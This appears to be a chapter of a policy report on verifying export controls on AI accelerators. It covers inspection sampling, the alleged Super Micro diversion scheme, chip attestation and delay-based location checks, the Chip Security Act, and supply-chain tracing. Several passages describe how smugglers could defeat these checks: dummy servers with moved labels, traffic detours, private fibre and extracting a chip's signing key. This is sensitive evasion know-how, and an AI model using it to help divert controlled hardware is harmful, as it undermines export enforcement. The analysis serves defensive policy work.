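The number of checks an inspector needs depends mainly on how small a loss they want to detect, and very little on the size of the site. Detecting a 1 per cent loss takes 299 checks in a very large stock and about 293 in a stock of 8,000. If an operator with 8,000 H100s sold 758 of them, the number that adds up to BIS's 12,000,000 TPP threshold, 9.5 per cent would be missing and 31 checks would be enough. Detecting the 20 unexplained chips in the earlier example of 8,240 would take more than 1,100 checks, so an inspector would do better to ask the operator where they went.

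The formula assumes that the checks are independent, and an inspector can easily break that assumption without noticing. Accelerators come eight to a server, and thieves tend to take whole servers. An inspector who reads 299 accelerator numbers by opening 38 servers has in effect made only 38 checks. If 1 per cent of the servers have been taken, the chance of detecting none of the losses is 0.99^38, or 68 per cent, rather than the 5 per cent the inspector expects.

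Sampling is also unsuitable for enforcing a flat ban on a vendor's equipment. A single Huawei switch among 625 would breach such a ban, and 59 random checks would find it only about 9 per cent of the time, so the inspector has to check all 625.

The larger weakness is that the formula counts only the bad machines that the test can recognise. Let *s* be the probability that a check exposes a false machine when it lands on one. The probability of missing everything is then

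(1 − *s* × *d*)^*n*

If the check is only of the sticker, and a dummy carries the right one, *s* is zero and the expression equals 1 for any value of *n*, so an inspector could read every label in the building and find nothing. If one forged sticker in ten looks wrong, catching a 5 per cent loss takes 598 checks instead of 59.

Switching the machine on brings *s* close to 1, so even a small sample can reveal a lot. If half the servers in a warehouse were dummies, switching on five at random would expose at least one 97 per cent of the time. An inspector with one day is therefore better off testing ten machines properly than reading a thousand labels.

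### The Super Micro case

Super Micro Computer, a Californian company, builds servers around Nvidia's accelerators. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the company's Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor they call a "fixer". The company is not a defendant.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Liaw and Chang directed executives at a South-East Asian firm, identified in the indictment only as "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States and sent them through its Taiwan facilities to Company-1. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Company-1 bought about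 $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

At an assumed price of $350,000 for a server with eight accelerators, the $510 million would have bought about 1,460 servers, or nearly 11,700 accelerators, in roughly three weeks. If each accelerator is counted as an H100, their combined computing power is about fifteen times the level at which the November 2026 rule requires a licence to serve Chinese customers. The full $2.5 billion would have bought about 7,100 servers, which would need around 70 megawatts to run.

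Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious as Company-1's orders grew, and they put holds on shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to lift the holds, and that Chang managed access during audits, arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases so that Company-1 would seem to have enough datacenter space.

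For the inspections, the defendants allegedly staged thousands of non-working replica servers in warehouses where Company-1 was supposed to be storing its purchases. Super Micro's auditors looked at some of them in August 2025. Before the Commerce Department's own post-shipment verification in December 2025, prosecutors say, warehouse surveillance cameras filmed Sun and a broker unpacking replicas, using a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them where needed, and putting the machines back in Super Micro boxes.

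One of the defendants also posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection, according to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that prosecutors also allege Sun made false statements to the Commerce officer. The Justice Department describes the staging as an attempt to pass the inspection and does not say whether the officer believed it.

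Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. This conviction came from a plea and covers only Sun. No jury has heard the evidence, and the court will not sentence Sun until September 2027, according to Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, reports that the court moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027, but the only source for this is a minor news site.

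On 8 December 2026 prosecutors announced a revised indictment that adds a Chinese citizen, Shuwei "Sam" Shao. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) links the scheme to Singapore-based Megaspeed and its customers. Shao allegedly used his own companies to hide that he was ordering servers for Megaspeed and for buyers in China. He is a fugitive and Chang is still at large, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Of the other two people charged so far, one has admitted guilt and one is awaiting trial.

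Super Micro says the alleged conduct broke its own policies. It dismissed Sun and cut ties with Liaw and Chang, and in August it said its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme. An Nvidia spokesperson told Fortune that the company gives no service or support to diverted systems (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro's cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*). That makes diverted servers harder to maintain, but evidently did not deter the buyers.

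If the prosecutors' account is right, reading serial numbers was the wrong test, and better ones were easy to carry out. An inspector could have asked to have a few randomly chosen servers opened and plugged in. Weighing them might also have helped, since Nvidia's own eight-H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms and a replica would have to match that. The unopened boxes were also suspicious, because accelerators lose value quickly and a company that had really spent $2.5 billion on them would have been in a hurry to unpack them.

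### Who would do the inspecting

BIS has never had many people for this work. In 2024 it had about a dozen export control officers abroad, with a single post covering most of South-East Asia. It completed about 1,500 checks on foreign buyers in fiscal year 2023, across all controlled goods. The bureau received about $191 million in 2025, and the Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for fiscal year 2027. Avellar and Grunewald think that even $450 million would not close the gap, and they also mention the bureau's outdated technology.

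For large datacenters, though, staff numbers look like a solvable problem. Suppose that 200 foreign sites hold enough accelerators to matter, and that two inspectors spend five working days on each visit, travel included, twice a year:

200 × 2 visits × 2 people × 5 days = 4,000 working days

That workload would require 20 inspectors, each working 200 days a year. If each inspector cost $500,000 a year, including travel and support, the total would be $10 million, or about 2 per cent of the requested budget.

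The rest of the market is harder to inspect. Nvidia sells through server builders and a few big distributors, and the distributors sell to many small resellers around the world. A reseller may hold fifty servers for a month in a rented unit, and by the time an officer has a visa and the host government's consent, the servers may have a new owner. No plausible number of inspectors could keep up with all these firms.

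Avellar and Grunewald suggest using accredited private auditors, paid by the exporter or the buyer. BIS has no such accreditation scheme. Auditors could work in places where BIS has no staff, and there could be far more of them. The Super Micro case is discouraging, though, because the company was already auditing its customer, and a "friendly" auditor allegedly undermined the process. An auditor who depends on the company under inspection for the next contract has a reason not to ask for servers to be opened. It would help if BIS picked the auditor for each visit, paid them from a common fund that exporters contribute to, and received the report before the client did. BIS could also repeat a few audits itself each year and withdraw accreditation from firms whose results prove wrong.

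### Checking without a visit

Some methods don't require travel to the site. For each one, the table gives Avellar and Grunewald's effectiveness rating and the obvious way to cheat. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, not test results.

| Method | Main costs | Rating | How an operator might cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official visit | Travel, skilled staff, host-state consent | High | Dummies with convincing labels |
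| Fixed cameras and live video sessions | Installing secure cameras; little for each session | Medium | False video; convincing dummies |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | A few hours of staff time | Medium | False video; convincing dummies |
| Random return of chips | Shipping, secure storage, idle servers | High | Fetching the chip back in time; relabelling another chip |
| Checking export documents | Clerical time, much of it open to automation | Low | Forged papers |

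An inspector using fixed cameras wants to know that the footage is live and comes from the right building. Avellar and Grunewald propose giving each camera a cryptographic certificate, so that the auditor can confirm which device is sending the footage, and placing the cameras within view of one another, so that if anyone tampers with one, another records it. The main worry is AI software that generates a convincing false feed in real time. Nuclear inspectors have a system that adds laser scanners to the cameras to detect movement across a boundary, so an operator would have to deceive both at once.

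Cameras are most useful after an inspector has tested the machines in a hall, because footage of the doors can then show that nobody has removed the machines. Continuous recording would also have captured the relabelling that prosecutors describe, since ordinary warehouse cameras did.

In a directed walkthrough, an employee carries a camera and follows the auditor's instructions, such as to turn left, open a particular rack, or hold up a code. Unpredictable instructions make it hard to substitute a prepared video. But the auditor sees only how the equipment looks, and a good dummy server can look real on video. The auditor should therefore also ask the employee to start a server the auditor chooses and show the result of a calculation. This takes a few more minutes and is the most valuable part of the walkthrough.

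In a random return, the chip travels instead of the inspector. BIS would keep a register of chips by serial number, draw some at random, and order their owners to send them to the nearest American embassy, consulate or commercial office within 24 to 48 hours. Staff there would check each chip and send it back. The sampling arithmetic is unchanged, so 59 requests would detect a 5 per cent loss with 95 per cent confidence. At $30,000 per H100, the chips in transit would be worth about $1.8 million. Removing one chip can idle the seven beside it, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS hold a reserve of chips to lend while the originals are away.

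A 48-hour deadline may be too long. Hong Kong is about four hours by air from Kuala Lumpur, so a smuggler on good terms with the buyer in Shenzhen might get one chip back in that time. Getting back 59 chips, each installed in someone else's running server, would be much harder. BIS should therefore send its requests in batches and prefer the 24-hour limit. The receiving office also needs equipment to power up the chips, since otherwise it can check only the stickers. Avellar and Grunewald would begin with a few places where the risk of diversion is high, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. Nobody has yet run such a programme for AI chips.

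### Lessons from arms and nuclear inspections

The Pentagon already checks serial numbers abroad on a large scale. When the United States supplies another country with certain sensitive military equipment, including Stinger and Javelin missiles and night-vision devices, its rules call for officials to check every item by serial number soon after delivery and normally once a year after that.

The war in Ukraine put this system under severe strain. The Pentagon's inspector general reported in January 2024 that, as of June 2023, checks were overdue on about $1.0 billion of the $1.7 billion worth of such items sent there, or 59 per cent. American officials could not go near the front, and there were too few of them in Kyiv. The Pentagon let Ukrainian units do their own reporting and gave them barcode scanners. An overdue check does not mean that a weapon is missing, and the inspector general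 did not examine whether anyone had diverted the weapons.

Chips in a datacenter are far easier to count than weapons on a battlefield, partly because weapons get fired. The Ukrainian figures still show the risk of promising to check everything. Ukraine was cooperative and the items were few compared with the world's stock of accelerators, yet inspectors fell behind on more than half of them. Completing a sample check is more useful than requiring a full count that officials never carry out.

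In the 1980s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency mainly visited facilities that governments had declared and checked that the declared nuclear material was there. Iraq passed these inspections while it ran a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly in buildings at the inspected site that the inspectors did not enter. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, the agency moved towards assessing each country as a whole, using all the information it could get about the country's nuclear activities, and sought wider rights of access to places that governments had not declared.

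Avellar and Grunewald draw the parallel with chips. An inspector who only confirms a list will miss whatever the operator left off it, such as an undisclosed warehouse or a subsidiary's second order of chips. BIS could compare what operators tell it with import statistics, resellers' advertisements, electricity use and property records. Such checks might have exposed Company-1's allegedly false leases, since calling the supposed landlord costs much less than flying to the warehouse.

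## Checking accelerators remotely

Inspectors have to travel, and an operator can prepare for their visit. An accelerator that is running and connected to a network can respond to queries from a computer in another country, which a dummy server with a convincing label cannot do. Attestation uses the response to establish which chip sent it and what firmware that chip runs, while location verification uses the response time to calculate how far away the chip could be.

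### How a chip proves its identity

Attestation is a signed message in which a device proves its identity and reports what firmware it runs. The device signs with a private key, which should never leave it, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

Nvidia's datacenter chips have been able to do this since the H100. The company built the feature for confidential computing, a mode that protects a customer's data from the company that owns the server. A hospital renting an H100 could check the chip before sending it patient records. According to Nvidia's developer documentation, the check works as follows:

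1. In the factory, Nvidia puts a private key into the chip. Every chip has a different one.
2. Nvidia issues a certificate, signed with a key of its own, stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia chip.
3. Whoever is checking sends the chip a fresh random number, the challenge.
4. The chip gathers its measurements, which are short fingerprints calculated from its firmware. Changing one character of the firmware produces a completely different fingerprint.
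5. The chip puts the measurements and the challenge into a report and signs it with its private key.
6. The checker tests the certificate, the signature and the challenge, and then compares the measurements with reference values, the known-good fingerprints for that version of the firmware.

Without the certificate, anyone could generate a key pair and claim it belonged to an H100. The challenge prevents an operator from recording one valid report, selling the chip, and replaying the recording for years.

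The measurements cover the firmware that the chip loads from its own board at start-up, the firmware that Nvidia's driver loads afterwards, and some of the chip's settings. They do not cover the AI model or the customer's program. Nvidia runs an online service that compares the measurements with reference values and returns a signed result. Customers can also make the comparison themselves with Nvidia's software, but that software normally gets the reference values from Nvidia, so a government relying on the check has to trust Nvidia about which firmware is correct.

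Attestation would let BIS distinguish working accelerators from dead ones, which the half-yearly stock counts it once planned could not do. A dead chip cannot sign anything, and a cheaper card with an H100 label has the wrong certificate. A computer can check all 8,000 accelerators in a large hall within minutes, so BIS would not have to sample.

BIS would need a register of the buyer and site for each chip, as Avellar and Grunewald propose. Without one, attestation would show only that some genuine H100s had responded. Even with a register, attestation does not show where a chip is, so an H100 smuggled to Shenzhen would still be verified as genuine.

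### From delay to distance

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. If a server at a known place sends a challenge and times the reply, the signal has covered the distance twice, so:

greatest possible distance = 200 km × delay in milliseconds ÷ 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds (ms) means that the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. It could be much closer, because cables follow roads and coastlines, routers hold messages in queues, and the chip needs time to prepare its signature. A chip 300 km away could answer in 3 ms in theory but might take 7 ms in practice, which would show only that it was within 700 km.

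These delays can only make a chip seem further away, so a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is near, but a slow one proves very little. The server should send hundreds of challenges and keep the fastest reply, because network queuing delays vary. Signing time is harder to remove, and every millisecond adds 100 km to the radius. Engineers can reduce it by having the chip and the server agree on a secret beforehand, so the timed reply needs only a quick calculation.

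Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the method's accuracy is about 20 miles (32 km) at best, equivalent to a delay of about a third of a millisecond. The method therefore could not detect an operator moving accelerators from an approved building to an unapproved one across town.

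Timing a chip's replies can show whether it is in China, which is BIS's main concern. If a chip in a Johor datacenter, about 25 km from a server in Singapore, replies to that server in 2 ms at its fastest, it must be within 200 km of the server, assuming the signal travels over ordinary fibre. The nearest part of China with datacenters is the island of Hainan, about 2,000 km from Singapore, and a chip there would need at least about 20 ms to reply over ordinary fibre. Even over special links such as microwave relays, which carry signals at close to 300 km per millisecond, it would need at least about 13 ms.

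### Several servers, borders and large countries

When several servers query a chip, each reply time gives a circle around that server, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap. Suppose a chip in Kuala Lumpur answers a server in Singapore, 310 km away, in 7 ms. The chip must then be within 700 km of Singapore, a circle that includes Singapore itself, most of peninsular Malaysia and much of Sumatra. If the chip also answers a server in Bangkok in 13 ms, it is within 1,300 km of Bangkok. Singapore is about 1,430 km from Bangkok, so the second reply rules out Singapore and everything south of it.

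However, 13 ms is close to the theoretical minimum between Bangkok and Kuala Lumpur. A more typical reply time of 25 ms gives a circle of 2,500 km, which contains the first circle and so adds no information. One server in Kuala Lumpur would be more useful than several distant ones, since a reply in 1 ms would place the chip within 100 km of it.

How fast the reply must be depends on how close the site is to the territory BIS wants to rule out. The distances in the table are approximate, and each server is in the city named.

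| Server | Territory to rule out | Distance | Reply must take less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | China (Hainan) | 2,000 km | 20 ms |
| Abu Dhabi | China (Xinjiang) | 2,400 km | 24 ms |
| Abu Dhabi | Iran (mainland coast) | 230 km | 2.3 ms |
| Bangkok | China (Yunnan) | 830 km | 8.3 ms |
| Hanoi | China (Guangxi) | 140 km | 1.4 ms |

An operator in Abu Dhabi can easily show that its chips are not in China, but it needs a fast connection to a nearby server to show that they are not in Iran. In Hanoi even honest operators would often fail, because router delays and signing time alone could use up the 1.4 ms.

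A large country may need more than one server if it is close to China. A chip in Kolkata is about 1,650 km from Mumbai and needs at least 16.5 ms to answer a server there. A circle with a 1,650 km radius around Mumbai includes part of Tibet, so the operator would need a server closer to Kolkata to prove that its chips were outside China. Brazil is larger than India, but one server in São Paulo would be enough to rule out China, which is more than 14,000 km away.

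### Cost, tests and Nvidia's software

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the firmware would cost under $1 million and that a network of servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The upper end of that range is more than the $10 million annual cost estimated earlier for visiting 200 sites twice a year. If the network covered a million chips, it would cost $2.50 to $12.50 a year per chip, compared with about $30,000 for an H100. The method is cheap because recent chips can already sign messages.

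Location verification has had little testing so far. According to Avellar and Grunewald, a rudimentary version has worked on H100s, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own, which measures the delay between chips and servers that Nvidia runs. Nvidia's version will reportedly appear first on Blackwell, the generation after the H100's. The early prototype shows that the chips can support location verification, but a trial in which a skilled team tries to fool the system would show more about its value against smugglers.

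Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, at first as an optional service. The owner of the accelerators installs a program on its servers that sends readings on the chips' condition and use to an Nvidia service. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the system combines these readings with communication delays to judge whether chips are at their authorised locations, and it covers more than 100,000 GPUs. At the price assumed earlier, Company-1, the buyer in the Super Micro case, could have bought more than half that number, about 57,000, with its $2.5 billion.

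On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer cloud providers that mainly rent out AI accelerators, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that Nvidia presented this as a way to combat possible smuggling and diversion, and that it will also apply BIS's new remote access rules to GPU servers worldwide. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date. The company had reportedly begun with South-East Asia, where partners must join a monitoring programme to have official status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

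The announcement came three days before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate about smuggling. The company also created the post of compliance chief, who will report to Huang and the board (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*). The timing suggests that Nvidia wanted something to show Congress, but the requirement could still be useful because the company can enforce it without a new law, by refusing to sell to customers that do not comply.

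The requirement's main weakness is that the program runs on the customer's computers, so a server's reading about itself is only a declaration unless the chip signs it. The requirement also misses buyers that are not neoclouds, such as a trading company that gets fifty servers from a small reseller. It would be most useful for listing chips that should be reporting but are not.

### The Chip Security Act

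Some members of Congress want to require such checks by law. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes the main provisions of the committee's version.

The Commerce Secretary would have one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern", but only "to the maximum extent practicable" and with techniques that are feasible on the date of enactment. This wording might not cover a chip already in a Malaysian datacenter unless someone moved it.

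The Act does not require location verification. Its definition of a mechanism covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including periodic on-site audits or stock counts. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, the options are facility inspections, company attestations and location signals that a GPU sends when it comes online. A company attestation is a firm's statement about its own chips and, unlike a report signed by the chip, provides no cryptographic proof. Commerce would choose among the options, so it could satisfy the Act with attestations and inspections alone.

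Rehman objects that "periodic" audits give operators time to prepare. Commerce could still choose random dates, but the passage does not require it to. The alleged staging of dummy servers before a scheduled visit in December 2025 is a good reason for the law to require short-notice audits.

A separate clause requires a rule, also within one year, under which companies must tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after they have had time to check or repair the mechanism. This matters because companies would have to report a chip that stops responding without explanation. The Act also allows but does not require Commerce to record the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman wants this record to be compulsory, and the case for that is strong, since remote checks need a register to compare the replies with.

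The committee extended Commerce's deadlines for the basic requirement and the reporting rule from 180 days to a year each. Commerce would also have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and could then take up to two more to require them, so if the law were enacted in December 2026, the mechanisms might not be required until December 2030. The first version said that the Secretary "shall" require the stronger mechanisms, and the committee changed this to "may".

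The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, wrote in March 2026 that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". It is fair to call location signals new and untested, but "potentially infeasible" is hard to defend as a criticism of a bill that would let Commerce rely on audits, which BIS already conducts.

Nvidia reportedly took a different view in private. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and co-sponsor of the Act, told MIT Technology Review that the company's representatives had answered technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, so the evidence is one supporter's account. His account is plausible because Nvidia decided to build the feature itself.

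The sponsors have tried to pass the Act as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress has passed every year for decades. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that lawmakers were moving three export-control measures into that bill, over China's objections. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, agreed to attach them. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed and names the Chip Security Act as one of the three. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026), quoting Politico, confirms the endorsement.

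House Republicans then published the negotiated text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December. РИА Новости's *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026), a short report by the Russian state news agency, describes two of the bill's chip provisions. One caps shipments of certain chips to China and Macau at half of what American customers receive, much like the condition BIS set in January. The other requires Commerce to refuse licences to send the most advanced chips to companies in China, Russia, Iran and other listed countries. The report does not mention location checks, but it is so short that this is only weak evidence that the bill omits them. The bill therefore probably includes the Chip Security Act, though this is not confirmed, and the wording may differ from the March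 version. The bill is not yet law.

### What a reply leaves out

A signed reply covers a single accelerator. In the hall of 1,000 servers described earlier, 8,000 accelerators could return signed replies, but these would give no information about the 625 switches, the management controllers or the cameras. An operator could pass every remote check while using a Huawei network throughout the building or running altered firmware on every management controller. Remote checks therefore help mainly against diversion.

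Remote checks do not show who is using the chips. A datacenter in Johor that rents all its capacity to a company in Beijing would pass every check, so enforcing the November 2026 rule on remote access depends on customer records.

The method also works only if a chip is switched on and connected. Avellar and Grunewald note that it cannot track chips during shipping and storage, which is when the Super Micro defendants allegedly diverted theirs. No landmark server would have received a signal from those chips in Malaysia or elsewhere in the region, and once the chips were in China, their new owners could have kept them off the public internet.

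The silence could still have been useful if each chip had been required to report from its approved site within, say, 60 days of delivery. Thousands of missing replies would have alerted BIS by the summer of 2025. Some honest buyers would also miss the deadline, because accelerators often wait in warehouses for a building or a power connection. BIS should therefore treat a missing reply as a reason to send an inspector, not as proof of smuggling. The inspector could ask to have a few of the silent machines switched on.

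Some datacenters, especially those doing government work, deliberately keep their accelerators off the internet. They could pass challenges through a gateway, which would add some delay, or accept more visits instead.

### Attacks on attestation and timing

A smuggler can attack location verification through the delay, the servers or the chip's key. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an operator can lengthen the delay by sending traffic on a detour. This could make a chip seem to be somewhere it is not if the system uses delay to estimate distance, but it only enlarges the circle of possible locations if the system uses delay to set a maximum distance. BIS should ask Nvidia which method Fleet Intelligence uses.

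They also warn that a private fibre link can shorten the delay by avoiding detours and queues. The link cannot carry a signal faster than light, so a chip in Hainan would still fail a 2 ms test from Singapore. Near a border, however, removing a few milliseconds may be enough to make a chip in Guangxi appear to be in northern Vietnam.

An attacker who takes over a landmark server can make it report any delay. More servers make this harder, and Avellar and Grunewald recommend a dense network of them near high-risk countries.

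The most serious attack is to extract the chip's private key. Whoever holds the key can sign as that chip, so an ordinary computer in Johor could respond in place of an accelerator in Shenzhen, with the delay and measurements the verifier expects.

In October 2025 a team including researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that uses physical access to a server to extract the secret keys that recent Intel and AMD main processors use for attestation. The team did not extract a key from an Nvidia accelerator, but it used the weakness in the main processor to undermine the protection Nvidia's chips give customers' data. Intel and AMD replied that they had not designed these features to resist attackers with physical access to the hardware. Nvidia said that physical controls reduce the risk.

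The makers' answer is reasonable for confidential computing, where a cloud company guards its building and has a reputation to lose. But it is much less reassuring for export control, where the suspect owns the building, can keep the hardware for years, and may gain millions of dollars by breaking its security.

Signed firmware helps to some extent. A chip that requires it runs only code its manufacturer has signed, and a further feature stops anyone from reinstalling an old version, but physical attacks can sometimes get past the signature check (Petrie and Aarne, 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*). Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, judge that security features in chips still have severe problems and that determined states could probably get around them until research advances. They write that insecure chips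 might have to be replaced.

Baker and colleagues were considering treaties between rival states, which is a harder problem than catching a dishonest reseller. Every accelerator has its own key, so a smuggler who diverted 8,000 of them would have to break into every one, unless a design flaw exposed many keys at once. The smuggler would also have to leave something behind to answer the challenges, and a single visit could expose it. Remote checks and inspections therefore work much better together than either does alone. A Chinese state laboratory with time and skilled engineers might still be willing to break into the chips one by one.

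### The fear of remote shut-off

An operator that lets an outsider check its chips remotely may worry that the outsider will later be able to shut them off. The two abilities are technically separate, because a chip can respond to a location check without being designed to stop working when it lacks authorization.

Petrie and Aarne describe how new firmware could make existing accelerators stop operating unless they received occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator. If each authorisation lasted 30 days, a hall of 8,000 H100s, worth about $240 million at $30,000 each, would need a new one every month. A network fault, a diplomatic dispute or a hacker who got into the authorising system could shut down the hall.

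Other designs would build the limit into the chip. Ansari describes one with up to 10,000 small security blocks spread across the processor, which would deduct from a usage allowance as the chip worked. The blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of the area of an H100. Ansari also cites an assessment that found no working prototypes of such mechanisms, and an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them. It would then take another four years before enough chips had them, according to the same estimate.

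Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, wrote in August 2025 that the company's chips have no kill switches or backdoors and should not have them, shortly after China's internet regulator raised suspicions that they did. Nvidia also describes its Fleet Intelligence software as read-only, meaning it can collect readings but cannot change how a GPU runs. An operator can test part of that claim by examining the software's code and watching what it sends and receives.

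Attestation gives the manufacturer some indirect power, though. If BIS accepted only the newest reference values, an operator would have to install every update to pass the check, and a future update could add an authorisation requirement. BIS could reduce this worry by accepting older versions without known security flaws, and by stating in the licence that a missing reply leads to an inspection and never to a shut-off. For any mechanism that can also disable chips, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve its use.

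Foster, by contrast, told MIT Technology Review that he plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. It would require advanced GPUs to have a licence to operate, which a system would verify before the chip could connect. A foreign operator deciding now whether to accept location checks would want to know whether such a law could apply to chips it has already bought.

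## Tracing hardware components to their makers

Inspectors can verify an accelerator's identity from its cryptographic signature, but most other parts in a datacenter can't produce one. To find out who made a management controller or a power supply, inspectors have to trace records back through the companies that handled it or take a sample apart in a laboratory.

The inspector has to distinguish a part's origin (who made it) from its integrity (whether anyone has altered it since). A Cisco switch that someone opened and modified in a warehouse has an approved origin but is unsafe. An optical module from the Chinese company InnoLight may breach a strict vendor ban and still work as its buyer expects. Invoices and serial numbers are mostly evidence of origin, while seals and laboratory tests are mostly evidence of integrity.

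### One chip's route to the hall

The management controller is a good part to trace because it is small and cheap and can take over the server it sits in. ASPEED, a Taiwanese company, designs many of these controllers and pays a chip factory to make them. The table shows a typical route from the factory, though companies differ in how much they record.

| Stage | Record left behind | What the record identifies |
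|---|---|---|
| Chip factory makes the wafers | Lot number, delivery papers | A batch of wafers |
| Packaging company cuts, encases and tests the chips | Lot and date code printed on each chip | A batch of perhaps thousands of chips |
| Component distributor sells them on reels | Reel label, invoice | A reel |
| Board assembler solders them on | Production log linking reels to boards | A circuit board, by serial number |
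| Server builder installs the board | Build record of the parts in each machine | A server, by serial number |
| Distributor or reseller sells the server | Invoice, waybill, export filing | A server, or only a quantity |
| Datacenter receives it | Receiving report, equipment register | A server, by serial number |

The chip usually has no serial number of its own, so an inspector can at best trace it to a batch. Even that depends on the board assembler's production log, the only record linking a particular board to the reel the chip came from. Assemblers keep these logs mainly to recall faulty boards and have no duty to show them to a foreign official.

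No company holds the whole record, because each knows only its own suppliers and customers. A datacenter's reseller, for example, does not know which reel a component came from. Tracing one controller back to its wafer can take the cooperation of half a dozen companies in several countries.

For accelerators, the later stages of the supply chain matter most, and the many small resellers there are the main difficulty. Avellar and Grunewald propose that auditors trace a random sample of chips by matching the purchase order and export filing with the carrier's tracking data and the receiving warehouse's log. Certifiers of sustainable commodities already trace goods in a similar way, and software could do much of the matching. But the two researchers expect the method to work only against fairly unsophisticated cheating, because companies can forge papers or use other firms to hide their involvement.

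Repairs also create gaps in a server's origin records. A server that left the factory with complete records may get a new power supply in its third year from whichever broker has one in stock.

### What happened when auditors bought from brokers

*DOD Supply Chain* (2012) describes a test of the broker market that the US Government Accountability Office ran for the Senate. Undercover buyers invented a company, with a made-up owner, staff and website, and joined two online platforms that sell hard-to-find military-grade electronics. Neither platform contacted the company's references.

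The buyers bought 16 parts. Seven were rare or obsolete parts with genuine part numbers. Five more had genuine part numbers, but the buyers asked for date codes from after production had ended, so no honest seller could have supplied them. The other four had part numbers that did not exist.

All 16 orders were filled, and none of the parts was legitimate. An independent laboratory tested the 12 with genuine part numbers and judged every one "suspect counterfeit", the strongest term it uses. The other four were bogus because their part numbers were not genuine. Of the 396 vendors that replied to the requests for quotes, 334 were in China, as were all 13 that supplied the parts.

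The laboratory's results for the seven rare parts show which tests are worth paying for:

| Test | Parts that failed |
|---|---|
| Visual inspection | 7 of 7 |
| Opening the package and examining the chip inside | 6 of 7 |
| Scanning electron microscope | 5 of 7 |
| Metal composition, by X-ray fluorescence | 4 of 7 |
| X-ray image | 2 of 7 |
| Package dimensions | 1 of 7 |
| Solderability | 0 of 7 |

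Visual inspection alone raised suspicion each time. The examiners saw scratches, mismatched colours and signs of resurfacing and relabelling. On one part, a solvent revealed traces of a different manufacturer's name and part number. The terminals of several parts contained no lead, although military standards require at least 3 per cent.

GAO states that its sample cannot be used to estimate how common counterfeits are. Its method also favoured fakes, because the buyers chose among the lowest prices and asked for parts that were scarce or impossible to supply. A datacenter that buys new servers from Dell faces a much lower risk. The results apply better to an operator that keeps eight-year-old switches running with spares from online brokers. The counterfeiters were also passing off old or inferior parts for profit, and a spy agency would presumably copy the surface finish more carefully.

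### Parts lists

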